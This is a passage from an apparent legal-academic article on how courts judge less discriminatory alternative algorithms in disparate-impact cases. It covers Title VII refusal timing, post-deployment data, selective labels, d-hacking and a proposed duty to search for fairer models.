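The weak point in the majority's reasoning is that it considered only what the city could have done in the five weeks after the task force reported. The city had been using merit for detectives since 1989 and could have begun work on a process for sergeants much sooner. There was some excuse for the delay, since organisations of minority officers had themselves expressed "great distrust" of subjective ratings in 1990. But if courts consider only the time after an employer's own advisers suggest an alternative, an employer can avoid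 refusing alternatives by never asking for advice.

### Whether someone must first propose the alternative

The idea that claimants must propose an alternative to the employer comes mainly from one sentence in the Seventh Circuit's *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003). The court wrote that claimants must "demonstrate a viable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it". It did not say whether they must do so before the employer makes the decisions they challenge.

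*Allen* concerned Chicago's 1998 sergeant promotions, which the city finally based partly on merit. It promoted 178 officers based on their scores on a written exercise and 73 based on merit.

| Route to promotion in 1998 | White officers | Black officers | Hispanic officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exercise | 9.8% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Merit | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Given the figures, an obvious alternative was to promote more people on merit. One group of officers proposed raising the share from about 30% to 35%, 40% or 50%, and on appeal they suggested 70%. The court complained that an employer cannot adopt a proposal that keeps changing. But this did not decide the case, because the city had rejected any increase. The officers lost because they had no evidence that a larger merit programme would choose equally qualified sergeants or keep the disparity small. Supervisors would have had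 to nominate many more people, and the evidence was that ratings become less reliable as nominations increase.

In *Jones*, the date of a proposal determined which claims could continue. From 1999 to 2006, the Boston police tested the hair of officers, cadets and applicants for drugs. More than 99% of white people and more than 98% of Black people passed. The ten claimants, all Black, had failed for cocaine, and most lost a job or a job offer. Their experts said that some Black people's hair was more likely to absorb traces of the drug from the environment. They proposed keeping the hair test but giving everyone who failed it a series of random urine tests before taking any action.

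The First Circuit held that a jury could find this alternative equally effective and less discriminatory. When the judges asked for evidence that it had been available, the claimants' lawyer pointed only to an expert's June 2003 affidavit suggesting it. The court therefore allowed claims only by people whom the department had selected for dismissal or suspension after receiving the affidavit.

*Jones* is weak authority for requiring a proposal. The judges noted that neither side had addressed the possible meanings of "refuses", and said they were following the Seventh Circuit "by default (rather than by decision)". The claimants had not argued that the combined test was available before 2003, though they might have had a good case, because the department was already using urine tests to check officers who had failed the hair test and gone through rehabilitation.

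The courts have not openly split on the question. In *Allen*, the Seventh Circuit used language that suggests someone must have proposed the alternative, while in *Adams* it asked whether Chicago had an opportunity to adopt it. *Adams* also shows that a proposal may not be enough, since a city task force had recommended merit promotions before the disputed decisions and the officers still lost. Boston could have acted on its proposal quickly by combining two tests it already used, whereas Chicago had to design a new procedure.

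A strict proposal rule would be hard on job applicants. An applicant may not know that a model has screened her, let alone be able to suggest another. King and Wang (2024) observe that even in litigation, few claimants or their lawyers have a library of alternative selection procedures at hand. If a proposal had to come before the decision, the first people a model harmed would almost never be able to use an alternative to prove their case. The present tense of "refuses" could make matters worse for them. An employer that had rejected thousands of people might adopt the better model as soon as someone sued, then argue that it owes nothing for the earlier decisions because it no longer refuses the alternative.

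### The wording in housing and credit

This language does not apply to a mortgage lender, because neither the Fair Housing Act nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains it. Regulators and courts set the tests for an alternative under those acts, and Black, Koepke and colleagues quote the main versions.

| Area | Wording about the alternative | Source | Mentions a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | The employer "refuses to adopt such alternative employment practice" | Title VII | Yes |
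| Housing | The purpose "could be served by another practice that has a less discriminatory effect" | 2013 federal regulation | No |
| Credit | The need can be met "by means that are less disparate in their impact" | Federal examination procedures for lenders | No |

HUD, the federal housing department, also declined to require that an alternative be "equally effective". It thought that standard less suitable for housing because the Act covers many practices that are hard to measure. But in *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that a housing claimant must show an "available" alternative, quoting one of its own Title VII cases but leaving out the words about refusal. A lender can therefore argue that it could not have used h2 at the time, but it has less basis for arguing that nobody had proposed h2.

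The regulation may not last. HUD (2026) proposed withdrawing it, but the withdrawal was still only a proposal in August, when a supplemental notice from HUD (2026) reopened the comment period. Withdrawing the regulation would leave *Inclusive Communities* in place.

The law on credit is less certain now that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its regulation, which had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. If courts still allow disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they will have no current regulation to guide them in deciding when an alternative counts as available.

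### Justifying a test after the event

Timing matters differently when an employer tries to justify its own test, because courts have generally accepted evidence gathered after the employer began using it. In *Albemarle*, the company hired a psychologist to study its tests about four months before the trial, although it had used them for years. The Supreme Court called the study "materially defective", as Lamber recounts, but did not list lateness among the defects. It did object that the study covered only experienced white workers, while the company gave the tests to new applicants, who were younger and often not white. The Court also warned judges to examine such studies with great care when a party to the case controls them.

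The later cases follow the same pattern. Boston relied largely on expert opinions that it collected for the lawsuit. The First Circuit considered whether the hair test was reliable, not whether the department had good reason to think so in 1999. In *Adams*, a 2000 ruling about a similar examination for lieutenants led the officers to concede that the 1994 examination was job-related.

Claimants seem to face a stricter rule on timing than defendants. In litigation over the 1998 promotions, Chicago agreed that choosing 30% of sergeants on merit was substantially as valid as using test scores alone. The Seventh Circuit was willing to assume that this was also true of the 1997 promotions, but the officers still lost because no validated procedure had existed at the time. But the city could defend its examination with a ruling made three years after the disputed promotions.

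Part of this difference follows from the statute. A test may predict good work before anyone has proved that it does. But an employer refuses an alternative at a particular time, so it makes sense to ask what the employer could have adopted then.

That explains why the alternative must have been available to the employer at the time, but not why proof of its quality must also date from then. If an employer can use a year of later performance records to show that its model worked, a claimant should be able to use the same records to show that another model would have worked equally well. Judge Williams took this view in *Adams*, reasoning that the later merit promotions, once considered, settled the question of validity and left only availability. Her approach is more consistent, although an employer could reply that it should not have to deploy a model before anyone has shown that it works.

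### Whether h2 was available

Suppose h1 and h2 are hiring models rather than mortgage models, so Title VII applies. An employer uses h1 and has shown that it is job-related. Whether the employer refused h2 depends on what had happened to h2 by then and on how the court reads the statute.

| Position of h2 when the employer chose h1 | If an opportunity is enough | If the employer must have known | If someone must have proposed it |
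|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, tested, found to have a smaller gap, and set aside | Refused | Refused | Refused only after a proposal |
| Never trained, but trainable in an hour | Possibly refused | Not refused | Refused only after a proposal |
| Trained and tied with h1, with only later data in its favour | Disputed | Not refused | Refused only after a proposal |

The claimant's case is strongest if the employer trained h2, measured its smaller gap and then set it aside. Black, Koepke and colleagues say that such a rejected model might be evidence that the employer knew of a less discriminatory option and refused it. A proposal should make little difference here, because its purpose is to inform the employer of an alternative, and the employer already has h2. The employer's best defence would be a real business reason for preferring h1, such as h1 being cheaper to run.

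Chicago once lost a case on similar facts. It had developed a merit process for promotions to lieutenant and identified the candidates, then dropped the process because of a state court's injunction. In *Brown v. City of Chicago* (1998), which the Seventh Circuit described in *Allen*, a federal trial judge found that the alternative had been available despite the injunction and that the city had violated Title VII. The majority in *Adams*, however, treated the same injunction as a sign that the city had not refused merit promotions, a view that is hard to reconcile with *Brown*. *Brown* at least suggests that an employer that has built an alternative cannot easily call it unavailable.

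The employer might instead have trained h2 without measuring its gap, perhaps because it kept demographic data away from its modellers. It could still have deployed h2 at any time. Its decision not to measure the gap protects it if the court requires knowledge that h2 was less discriminatory, but not if the opportunity to deploy h2 is enough.

If the employer never trained h2, the reasoning in *Adams* favours the claimant more than the result does. Chicago needed 19 months to create a merit process. An employer that already had the data and software might train h2 in an hour and test it within a week, so it could hardly argue that it lacked time. The claimant would also have better evidence than the officers in *Allen*, who could only guess whom a larger merit programme would have promoted. She could run h2 on the old applications and identify each person it would have selected.

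But a short training time does not prove that the employer could have found h2. Suppose the employer could have trained any of 5,000 versions, each in an hour, and only 20 of them were as accurate as h1 with a smaller gap. The claimant can name one of the 20 because her expert has searched for it. Before deployment, the employer would have faced all 5,000, which would take almost seven months to train on one machine or about two days on 100. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes an alternative under Title VII as one the employer could find "without undue hardship". Those words are not in the statute, but they fit the *Adams* majority's concern with what was feasible. The claimant would also have to name a particular model, because after *Allen* she could not rely on the general point that a fairer one almost certainly exists.

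If the employer instead trained both models and they tied, h2 was available in the ordinary sense, since the employer had the finished model and could have used it at no extra cost. But it had no reason to prefer h2. The claimant can argue that Title VII requires only that the employer refused the practice, and that an employer can refuse a practice without knowing its advantages. The employer will reply that, on the data it had, h2 was not yet a less discriminatory alternative, so it had no such alternative to refuse. *Adams* does not settle this, because the officers there failed to show that the city had any workable process to choose.

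A proposal would at least set a date from which the employer could no longer rely on the tie. Suppose 1,000 women apply each month, and h1 selects 510 of them while h2 would select 530. After eight months, a claimant's expert sends the employer an affidavit that identifies h2 and sets out the later data. The employer keeps using h1 for another four months. Over the year, h2 would have selected 240 more women than h1, 80 of them after the affidavit. If a court followed *Jones*, the alternative could support claims for those 80. Claims for the other 160 would require proof that h2 was already available and less discriminatory when the employer chose h1.

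## Judging an alternative model on data gathered after deployment

A claimant who relies on h2 has to show that it was less discriminatory than h1, and whether it was depends on which applicants the court considers. The two models had the same gap between men and women in the mortgage lender's test, but h2's gap was 2 percentage points smaller among the 20,000 people who applied later. Laufer and colleagues argue that neither result is enough by itself to show which model is less discriminatory. They propose that a court forecast how each model will perform on people it has not yet evaluated, and choose the data for that forecast based on the court's goal.

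### What the later data can measure

Data gathered after deployment are good evidence of disparity, because selection rates do not depend on who repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves these rates out of its analysis of missing outcomes because they can be estimated directly.

The claimant must also show that h2 is as accurate as h1, which is much harder. Suppose the two models disagree about 20% of the later applicants in each group.

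| Decision | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| Only h1 approves | 1,000 | 900 |
| Only h2 approves | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Neither approves | 3,000 | 3,800 |

Because the lender used h1, the 2,100 people whom only h2 would have approved never received a loan, and the later data do not show whether they would have repaid. The models made opposite predictions about each of these people, so exactly one was right each time. If all 2,100 would have repaid, h2 gains 10.5 percentage points of accuracy over h1 (2,100 ÷ 20,000), and if none would have, it loses the same amount.

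If the lender compared the models only on people it approved, the results would be misleading. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit algorithms showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

Statisticians have ways to deal with the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers training a second model to predict them and judging the first model against those predictions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) offers a method for evaluating a fixed model when outcomes are missing and the applicants have also changed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a formal test of whether any less discriminatory alternative exists. A court could use such methods, but it would have to accept assumptions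 about the people the lender turned away, and the parties would probably dispute those assumptions.

Measuring a model's accuracy after deployment is less difficult when the outcome becomes known regardless of the model's output. A hospital can record a patient's later illnesses whether or not its model selected that patient for extra care. Laufer and colleagues' doubts about such measurement are therefore more convincing for lending and hiring than for some medical uses.

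### Why a good score on existing data is not enough

Laufer and colleagues reject measuring accuracy on the lender's old records and disparity on the later applicants, which a court might do to combine the strengths of the two sets of data. They reject it because they prove, in Proposition 1, that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule will have perfect accuracy on one set of data and zero disparity on another.

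In the lender's case, such a rule is easy to write. It approves everyone in the old file who repaid, refuses everyone in that file who defaulted, and approves all 20,000 later applicants. It is 100% accurate on the old file, and its selection rate on the later file is 100% for both men and women, so the disparity is zero. It scores better than both h1 and h2 on accuracy and disparity, but a lender that used it would lend to everyone who applied.

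No sensible court would accept that rule as an alternative, but Laufer and colleagues argue that no clear line separates it from ordinary models. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts that an applicant will do whatever the most similar person in its training records did. It scores perfectly on those records because the closest match for each person in them is that same person. A large enough neural network can also fit its training records perfectly.

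An alternative model with better scores may be useful, but the proposition shows that scores alone cannot distinguish a useful model from one that has memorised the data. A legal definition that relied only on scores would therefore let almost any claimant produce an alternative.

### Projected performance and what counts as reasonable

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its projected performance on new people. A model qualifies if its projected accuracy is at least as high as that of the firm's model and its projected disparity is significantly lower.

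A firm normally makes such projections with held-out data. Laufer and colleagues say that a court has none, because the claimant may have used every available record to find the alternative. They would have the court apply a standard of reasonableness and pay particular attention to each model's complexity. Suppose the lender had too few records to train a complicated model reliably, so it chose a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score from the applicant's details. The claimant then offers a large neural network that does better on both the old and the later files. The court would still have to ask whether the network is likely to do better on the next applicants, since a more complex model can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

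The comparison is easier if the two models are of the same type. If h1 and h2 came from the same training program with different random starting numbers, neither is more likely to have overfitted, so the court can compare them by testing both on a representative set of applicants. For models of different types, Laufer and colleagues offer no general rule and expect courts to decide case by case.

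A model's complexity is an imperfect guide to how well it will perform on new data. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge recent research in which some very large models performed well on such data, contrary to the traditional view. A court that distrusted every complex alternative could reject some good ones.

The word "significantly" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a difference is too large to be due to chance, or large enough to matter in practice. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 survey by Tobia of how federal appeals courts treat disparities in employment cases. Six of those courts endorsed asking whether a disparity was large enough to matter, three opposed it, and three had no clear precedent. The lender could argue that a difference of 2 points is too small to matter, and the claimant would answer that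 it meant 200 more mortgages for women.

### Three purposes and the data that suit them

Laufer and colleagues argue that an alternative model can serve three purposes in discrimination law, and they recommend different data for each. It can establish that a firm discriminated in the past, correct the firm's future decisions, or give firms a reason to avoid discrimination.

| Purpose | Suitable data | Result for the lender |
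|---|---|---|
| Establishing past discrimination | Pre-deployment data | The models tied, so h2 is not an alternative |
| Correcting future decisions | All the data, including later data | h2 is probably the better model |
| Deterring discrimination | Pre-deployment data | The lender can check its position before it deploys a model |

Laufer and colleagues reject using the later data to establish past discrimination, even though those data describe the people whom h1 affected. They argue that only the earlier data can distinguish a firm that developed its model badly from one that developed it well and was unlucky.

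A lender choosing a model for future decisions has good reason to combine both sets of data, because most of the evidence comes from the later applicants. The combined data cover 11,000 men and 11,000 women, and the gap is 8.9 points for h1 and 7.1 points for h2. The better forecast is that h2 will continue to have the smaller gap.

Deterrence works best if a firm can tell in advance what a court will hold against it. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a firm defending its model should have to show that it searched reasonably for alternatives before deploying the model. If a court could always find a better model using data that did not exist at the time of the search, even a thorough search would give the firm little protection.

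The first of two difficulties with this scheme concerns the purpose of disparate impact law. A claimant can prove the initial disparity with later data, regardless of what the firm expected, and may argue that the court should treat the alternative in the same way. On that view, the law is concerned with avoidable effects rather than blame, and Laufer and colleagues have reintroduced fault at the last step. The firm's best reply is that an effect is avoidable only if someone had a way to avoid it. The lender could have avoided the effect by deploying h2, but it had no reason to do so.

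The other difficulty is that courts normally order a defendant to change its practices only after finding that it broke the law. If the pre-deployment data show no violation, a court may have no basis for ordering the lender to adopt h2, even though the later data favour that model. The claimant would then need to challenge the lender's continued use of h1 after the new evidence appeared, rather than its original choice.

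### An advantage the lender could not have seen

How much the lender could have learned from its test depends on how many people were in it. Only the people on whom h1 and h2 disagree affect the difference between the models' disparities. If neither model really favours women more than the other, each disagreement is like a coin toss.

With a 20% rate of disagreement, the lender's test contained 200 men and 200 women about whom the models differed. In 400 coin tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails typically varies by about √400, or 20. Since each group had 1,000 people, 20 people amount to 2 percentage points. More generally, with n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two disparities is approximately

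√(2 × 0.20 ÷ n).

| | People in each group | Standard error | A 2-point difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's test | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 1.0 |
| Later applicants | 10,000 | 0.63 points | 3.2 |

A difference of 2 points was therefore too small for the test to detect reliably. Even if h2 really had a 2-point advantage, the test would have shown a tie or an advantage for h1 about 16% of the time. Among the later applicants, the same difference is hard to explain as chance.

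This supports the lender's claim that it could not have known, but only for a test of that size. The lender would have needed about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it had 100,000 old records and tested on only 2,000 of them, its ignorance would be partly its own doing. A court that considered only the firm's own test could reward firms for testing on too few people. The court would do better to ask what a careful firm could have learned from all the records it held or could easily have obtained.

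### An advantage that comes from luck

h2 is an unusually favourable example for the claimant because the lender itself had already narrowed the choice to two models. A claimant who comes to court with the later data could instead train 100 alternatives and present whichever has the smallest gap.

Suppose that none of the 100 is really any better than h1, and that luck affects each comparison independently with a standard error of 0.63 points. The luckiest of 100 results will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value:

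2.5 × 0.63 ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The claimant could therefore expect to present a model with an apparent gap of 7.4 points instead of 9, even though it would do no better than h1 on the next applicants. By luck alone, a single model named in advance would show an apparent advantage of 2 points or more in about one case in 1,300, while the best of 100 models would show one in about one case in 13.

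Real alternatives are rarely independent, since the claimant compares all of them with the same h1 on the same applicants. If the comparisons had a correlation of 0.5, the expected advantage from luck would fall to about 1.1 points. A claimant who tried thousands of models could raise it again.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, named this danger after p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until a result looks statistically significant. In one experiment, they trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records, using a method designed to reduce disparity between men and women, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average disparity, about 20%, compared with 9 to 11% for the other three. But on one of the ten divisions its disparity was only 6.7%, and it appeared to be the fairest of the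 four.

Black and colleagues were mainly worried about firms that exaggerate their own models' fairness. Smaller test sets make that easier. With 1,000 people in each group, the best of 100 equally discriminatory models would appear about 5 points fairer than it was. Laufer and colleagues apply the same idea to claimants, who can search through models that looked identical before deployment for one that happens to look better on later data.

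Some differences between models are real, however, rather than the result of luck. Hays and colleagues trained thousands of models on samples of 3,000 records and then measured them on the full datasets from which the samples came. The models' disparities often differed by about 20 percentage points from lowest to highest, while their accuracy usually differed by less than 5. Because each full dataset was treated as the whole population, a lucky test sample could not have produced that spread. Hays and colleagues expect less variation in industry, where lenders train on far more records. Still, the measured advantage of the best of a claimant's 100 models may well be partly real and partly luck.

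The lender can thus make two separate objections to an alternative that a claimant finds in later data. One is that the advantage is real but the lender could not have known about it, and the other is that the advantage does not exist. More data can answer the second objection by strengthening the case that h2 is better, but they do not show that the lender should have chosen it.

### Whether a court can obtain held-out data

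Laufer and colleagues say that a court has no held-out data, which is true if the claimant has already searched all of it. But a court could stop the claimant from searching all the data, or wait for more to be collected. The lender trained h1 and h2 before any of the later applicants applied, so data on those applicants is a fair test of both models until someone uses it to choose an alternative.

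Before the claimant receives the later records, the court could have a neutral expert set half of them aside. The claimant would search the other half, which contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and name one model. The standard error at that sample size is about 0.9 points, so luck alone could make the best of 100 models look 2.2 points better. The expert would then run the chosen model on the reserved half. A model that looked better only by luck would on average show no advantage there, while a model with a real 2-point advantage would usually keep most of it.

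If the claimant has already seen all the existing data, the alternative model can be tested on people who apply after the claimant names it, because it can't have been fitted to them. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month, there will be 8,000 new people in each group after eight months, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

Auerbach and colleagues designed a formal version of the first method. An analyst divides the data randomly in half, uses one half to find a promising alternative, and uses the other to test whether that alternative is more accurate for each group and less unequal between them. The analyst repeats this with several random divisions and takes the median p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced the result. To keep the overall risk of a false finding at 5%, the median must be below 2.5%.

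Repeating the division makes cheating harder. An analyst who needed only one successful division could keep dividing the data in secret and report the best result. If each attempt were independent and had a 5% chance of a false success, ten attempts would produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. Auerbach and colleagues require about half the divisions to succeed, so a single lucky one is not enough. They show that in the simplified case of independent results, seven divisions are enough to make the method harder to manipulate than a single division.

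The method does not prevent every kind of manipulation. An analyst whose search finds nothing could search another way and rerun the whole test. Black and colleagues suggest that firms commit to a testing plan in advance and record every analysis. They also propose that regulators test models on a hidden set of people and change that set regularly, because developers can gradually fit their models even to data they cannot see. A court could impose similar rules on a claimant's expert.

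Getting the data may be the claimant's larger problem. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, straightforward ways of finding an alternative model require access to the firm's trained model, a large part of its training data, or both. Most claimants could get these only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

A reserved or newer sample would reduce the need for courts to guess from a model's complexity whether its results will last. It would still lack outcomes for people the lender refused, so accuracy would remain in dispute. It also would not help a court decide whether the lender acted wrongly when it chose h1. The claim that no held-out data exist is therefore too strong, but Laufer and colleagues' view about past conduct rests mainly on what the lender could have known, which a new sample cannot change.

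### How often the best choice beforehand stays best

Laufer and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a firm that searches in good faith will choose the model that later proves least discriminatory. They used two public datasets and measured disparity between men and women. The Adult dataset has 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The German Credit dataset has 1,000 records, and the models predicted who was creditworthy.

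The researchers divided each dataset into three parts, for training, evaluation and a final test. For each combination of dataset, model type and search method, they trained 10,000 models that differed only by chance, some in the random number that started the training program and others in the random sample of training records. To imitate a firm's search, they sampled up to 100 of these models and chose the one with the smallest disparity on the evaluation data. They then checked that model on the test data, which represented later applicants. They repeated each search 2,000 times.

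| Data | Type of model | What varied | Average change in disparity, in points | How often the chosen model was the least disparate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest | Random number | −0.6 | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Training sample | −0.2 | 1.05% |
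| German Credit | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.4 | 1.75% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Random number | +0.2 | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Training sample | −0.6 | 1.25% |

On the Adult data, the model chosen by the search had a significantly smaller disparity than the average candidate in all four settings. It also predicted income slightly better with the random forests, but significantly worse with logistic regression, where it might not have met a firm's needs.

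On the German Credit data, the search produced no statistically significant change in disparity. It found the least disparate of 100 models about 1% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking one at random. Laufer and colleagues attribute these results to the small number of records and the models' small initial disparities.

Even in the most successful setting, the firm would have passed over the least disparate model more than a quarter of the time. Some legal scholars have suggested that a firm should be liable if it considered and rejected a model that turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that this may be a bad idea, because examining more models creates more evidence against the firm. A firm that examines 100 models has to reject 99, and one of those will often look better in hindsight.

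That is a good argument against treating every rejected model as proof of wrongdoing. It is weaker if the rejected model was clearly better on the firm's own data at the time. The percentages in the last column also make firms look less capable than they are, since choosing the second-best of 100 models counts as a failure even if it was a tiny fraction of a point worse. A court would normally care more about how much disparity the firm could have avoided than about whether it found the best model.

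The experiment also favored firms because the test records came from the same dataset as the training records. To see what happens when the population changes, Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage records from Boston's Suffolk County and then applied them to a more rural part of the Boston area.

| Type of model | Disparity in Suffolk County | Disparity in the second area |
|---|---|---|
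| Random forest | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Decision tree | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| Logistic regression | 8.7% | 30.6% |

The random forest was narrowly the fairest model in Suffolk County, but the support vector machine, another common type of model, was the fairest in the second area. A lender choosing between those two on the Suffolk County results would have had good reason to pick the random forest, even though it was the wrong choice for the second area. The lender would have had much less excuse for choosing logistic regression, which was the least fair in both places. An unforeseen change can therefore excuse a close choice, but not the choice of a model that had already done worse in the firm's own tests.

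### How later data can help the firm

A firm may want to use the later data in its defense. Suppose a claimant obtains the lender's old test file, tries 100 alternatives on it, and finds a third model, h3, with a gap of 3 points instead of 8. Luck alone would produce an advantage of about 5 points in a file of that size. The lender runs h3 on the 20,000 later applicants and finds a gap of 9 points, the same as h1's. It can then argue that h3 was never a less discriminatory alternative.

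A strict rule that only pre-deployment data count would bar the lender from making this argument. If the claimant may not use later data to show that h2 was better, the lender should not be able to use them to show that h3 was no better. The lender might then be liable for failing to choose a model that would not have helped anyone.

A court could avoid that result in two ways without abandoning the rule. First, it could insist on a proper projection from the old data. If it knew the claimant had tried 100 models on 1,000 people per group, it would discount most of a 5-point advantage even without seeing the later applicants. Second, it could use the pre-deployment data to decide whether the lender should have chosen h3, and the later data to decide whether that choice would have made any difference to women who applied. This would separate the lender's conduct from its consequences, much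 as negligence law separates breach from causation, though disparate-impact law does not formally divide the question this way.

Later data may also show that a model did better in use than in testing. If h1's gap had fallen from 8 points to 1, a claimant would struggle to prove any disparity, and the lender would not need to defend its choice.

### Challenging the training data or the prediction target

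The comparison so far relies on the assumption that the lender had suitable records and was trying to predict the right thing. Laufer and colleagues make that assumption to simplify their analysis, and they accept that a claimant can challenge it. Later data can help the claimant do so even if the court refuses to use them to compare h1 with h2.

A claimant might argue that the old records did not represent the people who would later apply. Suppose 5% of the people in the lender's file were self-employed, compared with 30% of later applicants. The later data prove the mismatch even without repayment information. To show fault, the claimant would still need evidence that the lender should have expected the difference. A plan to advertise to small-business owners, written before the lender chose h1, would be strong evidence. If the self-employed applicants came only because a competing lender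 unexpectedly closed, the lender would have a good answer.

The prediction target is often easier to criticise than the choice of model, because a firm chooses the target before it trains any model. The health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 selected patients for extra care by predicted cost, which underestimated the needs of Black patients. Switching to another model that also predicted cost would not have removed the problem.

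Auerbach and colleagues returned to that case with records of 48,784 patients, 5,582 of them Black and 43,202 white. The hospital's algorithm automatically enrolled the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores. The researchers trained new models to predict how many active chronic illnesses each patient would have the following year, and used them to enrol the same share of patients. They called a model more accurate if the patients it enrolled in each group were sicker, and fairer if the enrolled Black and white patients were more equally sick. This measure of fairness differs from the selection-rate disparity in the mortgage example.

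In the first of their seven random divisions of the data, the new model did better on every measure.

| Average number of chronic illnesses among enrolled patients | Hospital's algorithm | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.33 | 7.44 |
| White patients | 5.14 | 7.35 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.09 |

The other six divisions gave similar results, with a median p-value of 0.0001. Auerbach and colleagues found that the hospital could have reduced the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group. They could measure accuracy for all patients because the hospital had recorded their illnesses whether or not it enrolled them. The programme might have affected patients' health, so they repeated the analysis with illnesses from the year of enrolment and got similar results.

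The result depended on what the hospital was trying to achieve. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by patients' healthcare costs instead of their illnesses, they could no longer show that a better algorithm existed. A hospital that said its programme was meant to save money would have a stronger case than one that said it was meant to help the sickest patients. A claimant would have to challenge the hospital's stated purpose before offering an alternative.

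Using later data this way avoids much of the unfairness that worries Laufer and colleagues. The records of patients' illnesses show how much harm the choice of target did, but the hospital could have seen the danger without them by asking what healthcare costs measure.

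## How much searching before deployment is enough

The mortgage lender can truthfully say that its test gave it no reason to prefer h2, but a court may ask why it tested only two models. If the lender could have trained a third model on the same records in another afternoon, and that model had a gap of 5 points, the tie between h1 and h2 is a poor excuse. A firm that says it could not have known about a harm has to show that it searched for alternatives, and nobody has settled how much searching is enough.

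### The case for a duty to search

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black and colleagues argue that a firm should have to search for a less discriminatory model before it deploys one with unequal effects. They think that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, but that developers who measure only accuracy are unlikely to find it. A firm already trains and compares candidate models, so it can measure their disparities with little extra work, while a claimant would first need the firm's model, data and records.

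Black and colleagues place this duty at the second step of a disparate-impact claim, where the firm justifies its model as a business necessity. They say it makes little sense to call a model necessary if a reasonable search would have found another that did the same job with less disparity. The firm would therefore have to prove that it had searched.

No court had ruled on a duty to search for alternatives when its proponents made their case in 2024, and some of their support has since weakened. They relied partly on the Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers to investigate alternatives. The EEOC now plans to withdraw those guidelines, though the words "business necessity" in Title VII have not changed. The proponents also hoped for clearer rules from the CFPB and HUD, but both agencies have moved in the opposite direction.

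The duty would have four parts. A firm would need to:

- collect or estimate the demographic data needed to measure disparities
- test for disparities before deployment and regularly afterwards
- search for alternatives, and record why it stopped
- have a process for deciding when to adopt an alternative.

The firm would have to make a reasonable effort to find a less discriminatory model, but it would not have to find the least discriminatory one. It could not use money already spent on a worse model as an excuse. It would have to make any change that paid for itself through better accuracy, and follow practices that research had shown to work. The larger the disparity, the more the firm would have to spend.

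A claimant might still find a better model after the firm has made a reasonable search. Black and colleagues would then make the firm adopt that model but would not hold it liable for having missed it. The mortgage lender would have to switch to h2 but would not be liable for its earlier use of h1, provided that its original search was adequate.

Their main practical example is Upstart, an online lending company that agreed in December 2020 to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then retrained the model with different combinations of inputs and different training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller disparities.

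Upstart and the monitor disagreed over whether those alternatives were equally good. Upstart's measure of performance was uncertain by about 10 points either way at 68% confidence and 20 points at 95%. The monitor reasoned that a model within that range would probably serve the company equally well. Upstart replied that the proposed alternative would reduce the accuracy of its predictions unacceptably, and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The search had also taken almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model being examined. Black and colleagues, two of whom had advised a civil rights organisation involved in the project, conclude that Upstart could have searched faster and more cheaply during development.

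### The objection that a search has no natural end

Scherer, King and Mrkonich (2019), in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, conclude by contrast that model multiplicity means an employer can never be sure that a claimant will not find a better model. Many training programs make small adjustments until none improves the model. That does not guarantee the best model, and checking every possibility is impractical.

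They consider it "punitive" to make an employer pay for past decisions because of a model it had never heard of. Under their proposal, a claimant could win compensation only if the employer had "considered and rejected" a reasonable alternative. A model found later would bind the employer only from then on.

Lenders have a similar complaint. Hays and colleagues quote Richard Pace, a fair lending consultant, who wrote in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". HUD's guidance on cost has been inconsistent. In 2020 it said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, but in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more. Stopping a search early can also mean missing suitable alternatives. Black and colleagues cite a vendor, FairPlay, that found none in 100 searches but some in 300.

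Both proposals would make a firm adopt a better model that a claimant finds, and neither would make it pay for missing a model that a reasonable search would not have revealed. If the firm never searched, Scherer and colleagues would not hold it liable unless the claimant could prove intentional discrimination, while Black and colleagues would. The rule from Black and colleagues is better suited to a claim that does not depend on intent, but applying it requires an answer to Pace's question about where the search ends.

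### Why the best model is hard to find and a good one may not be

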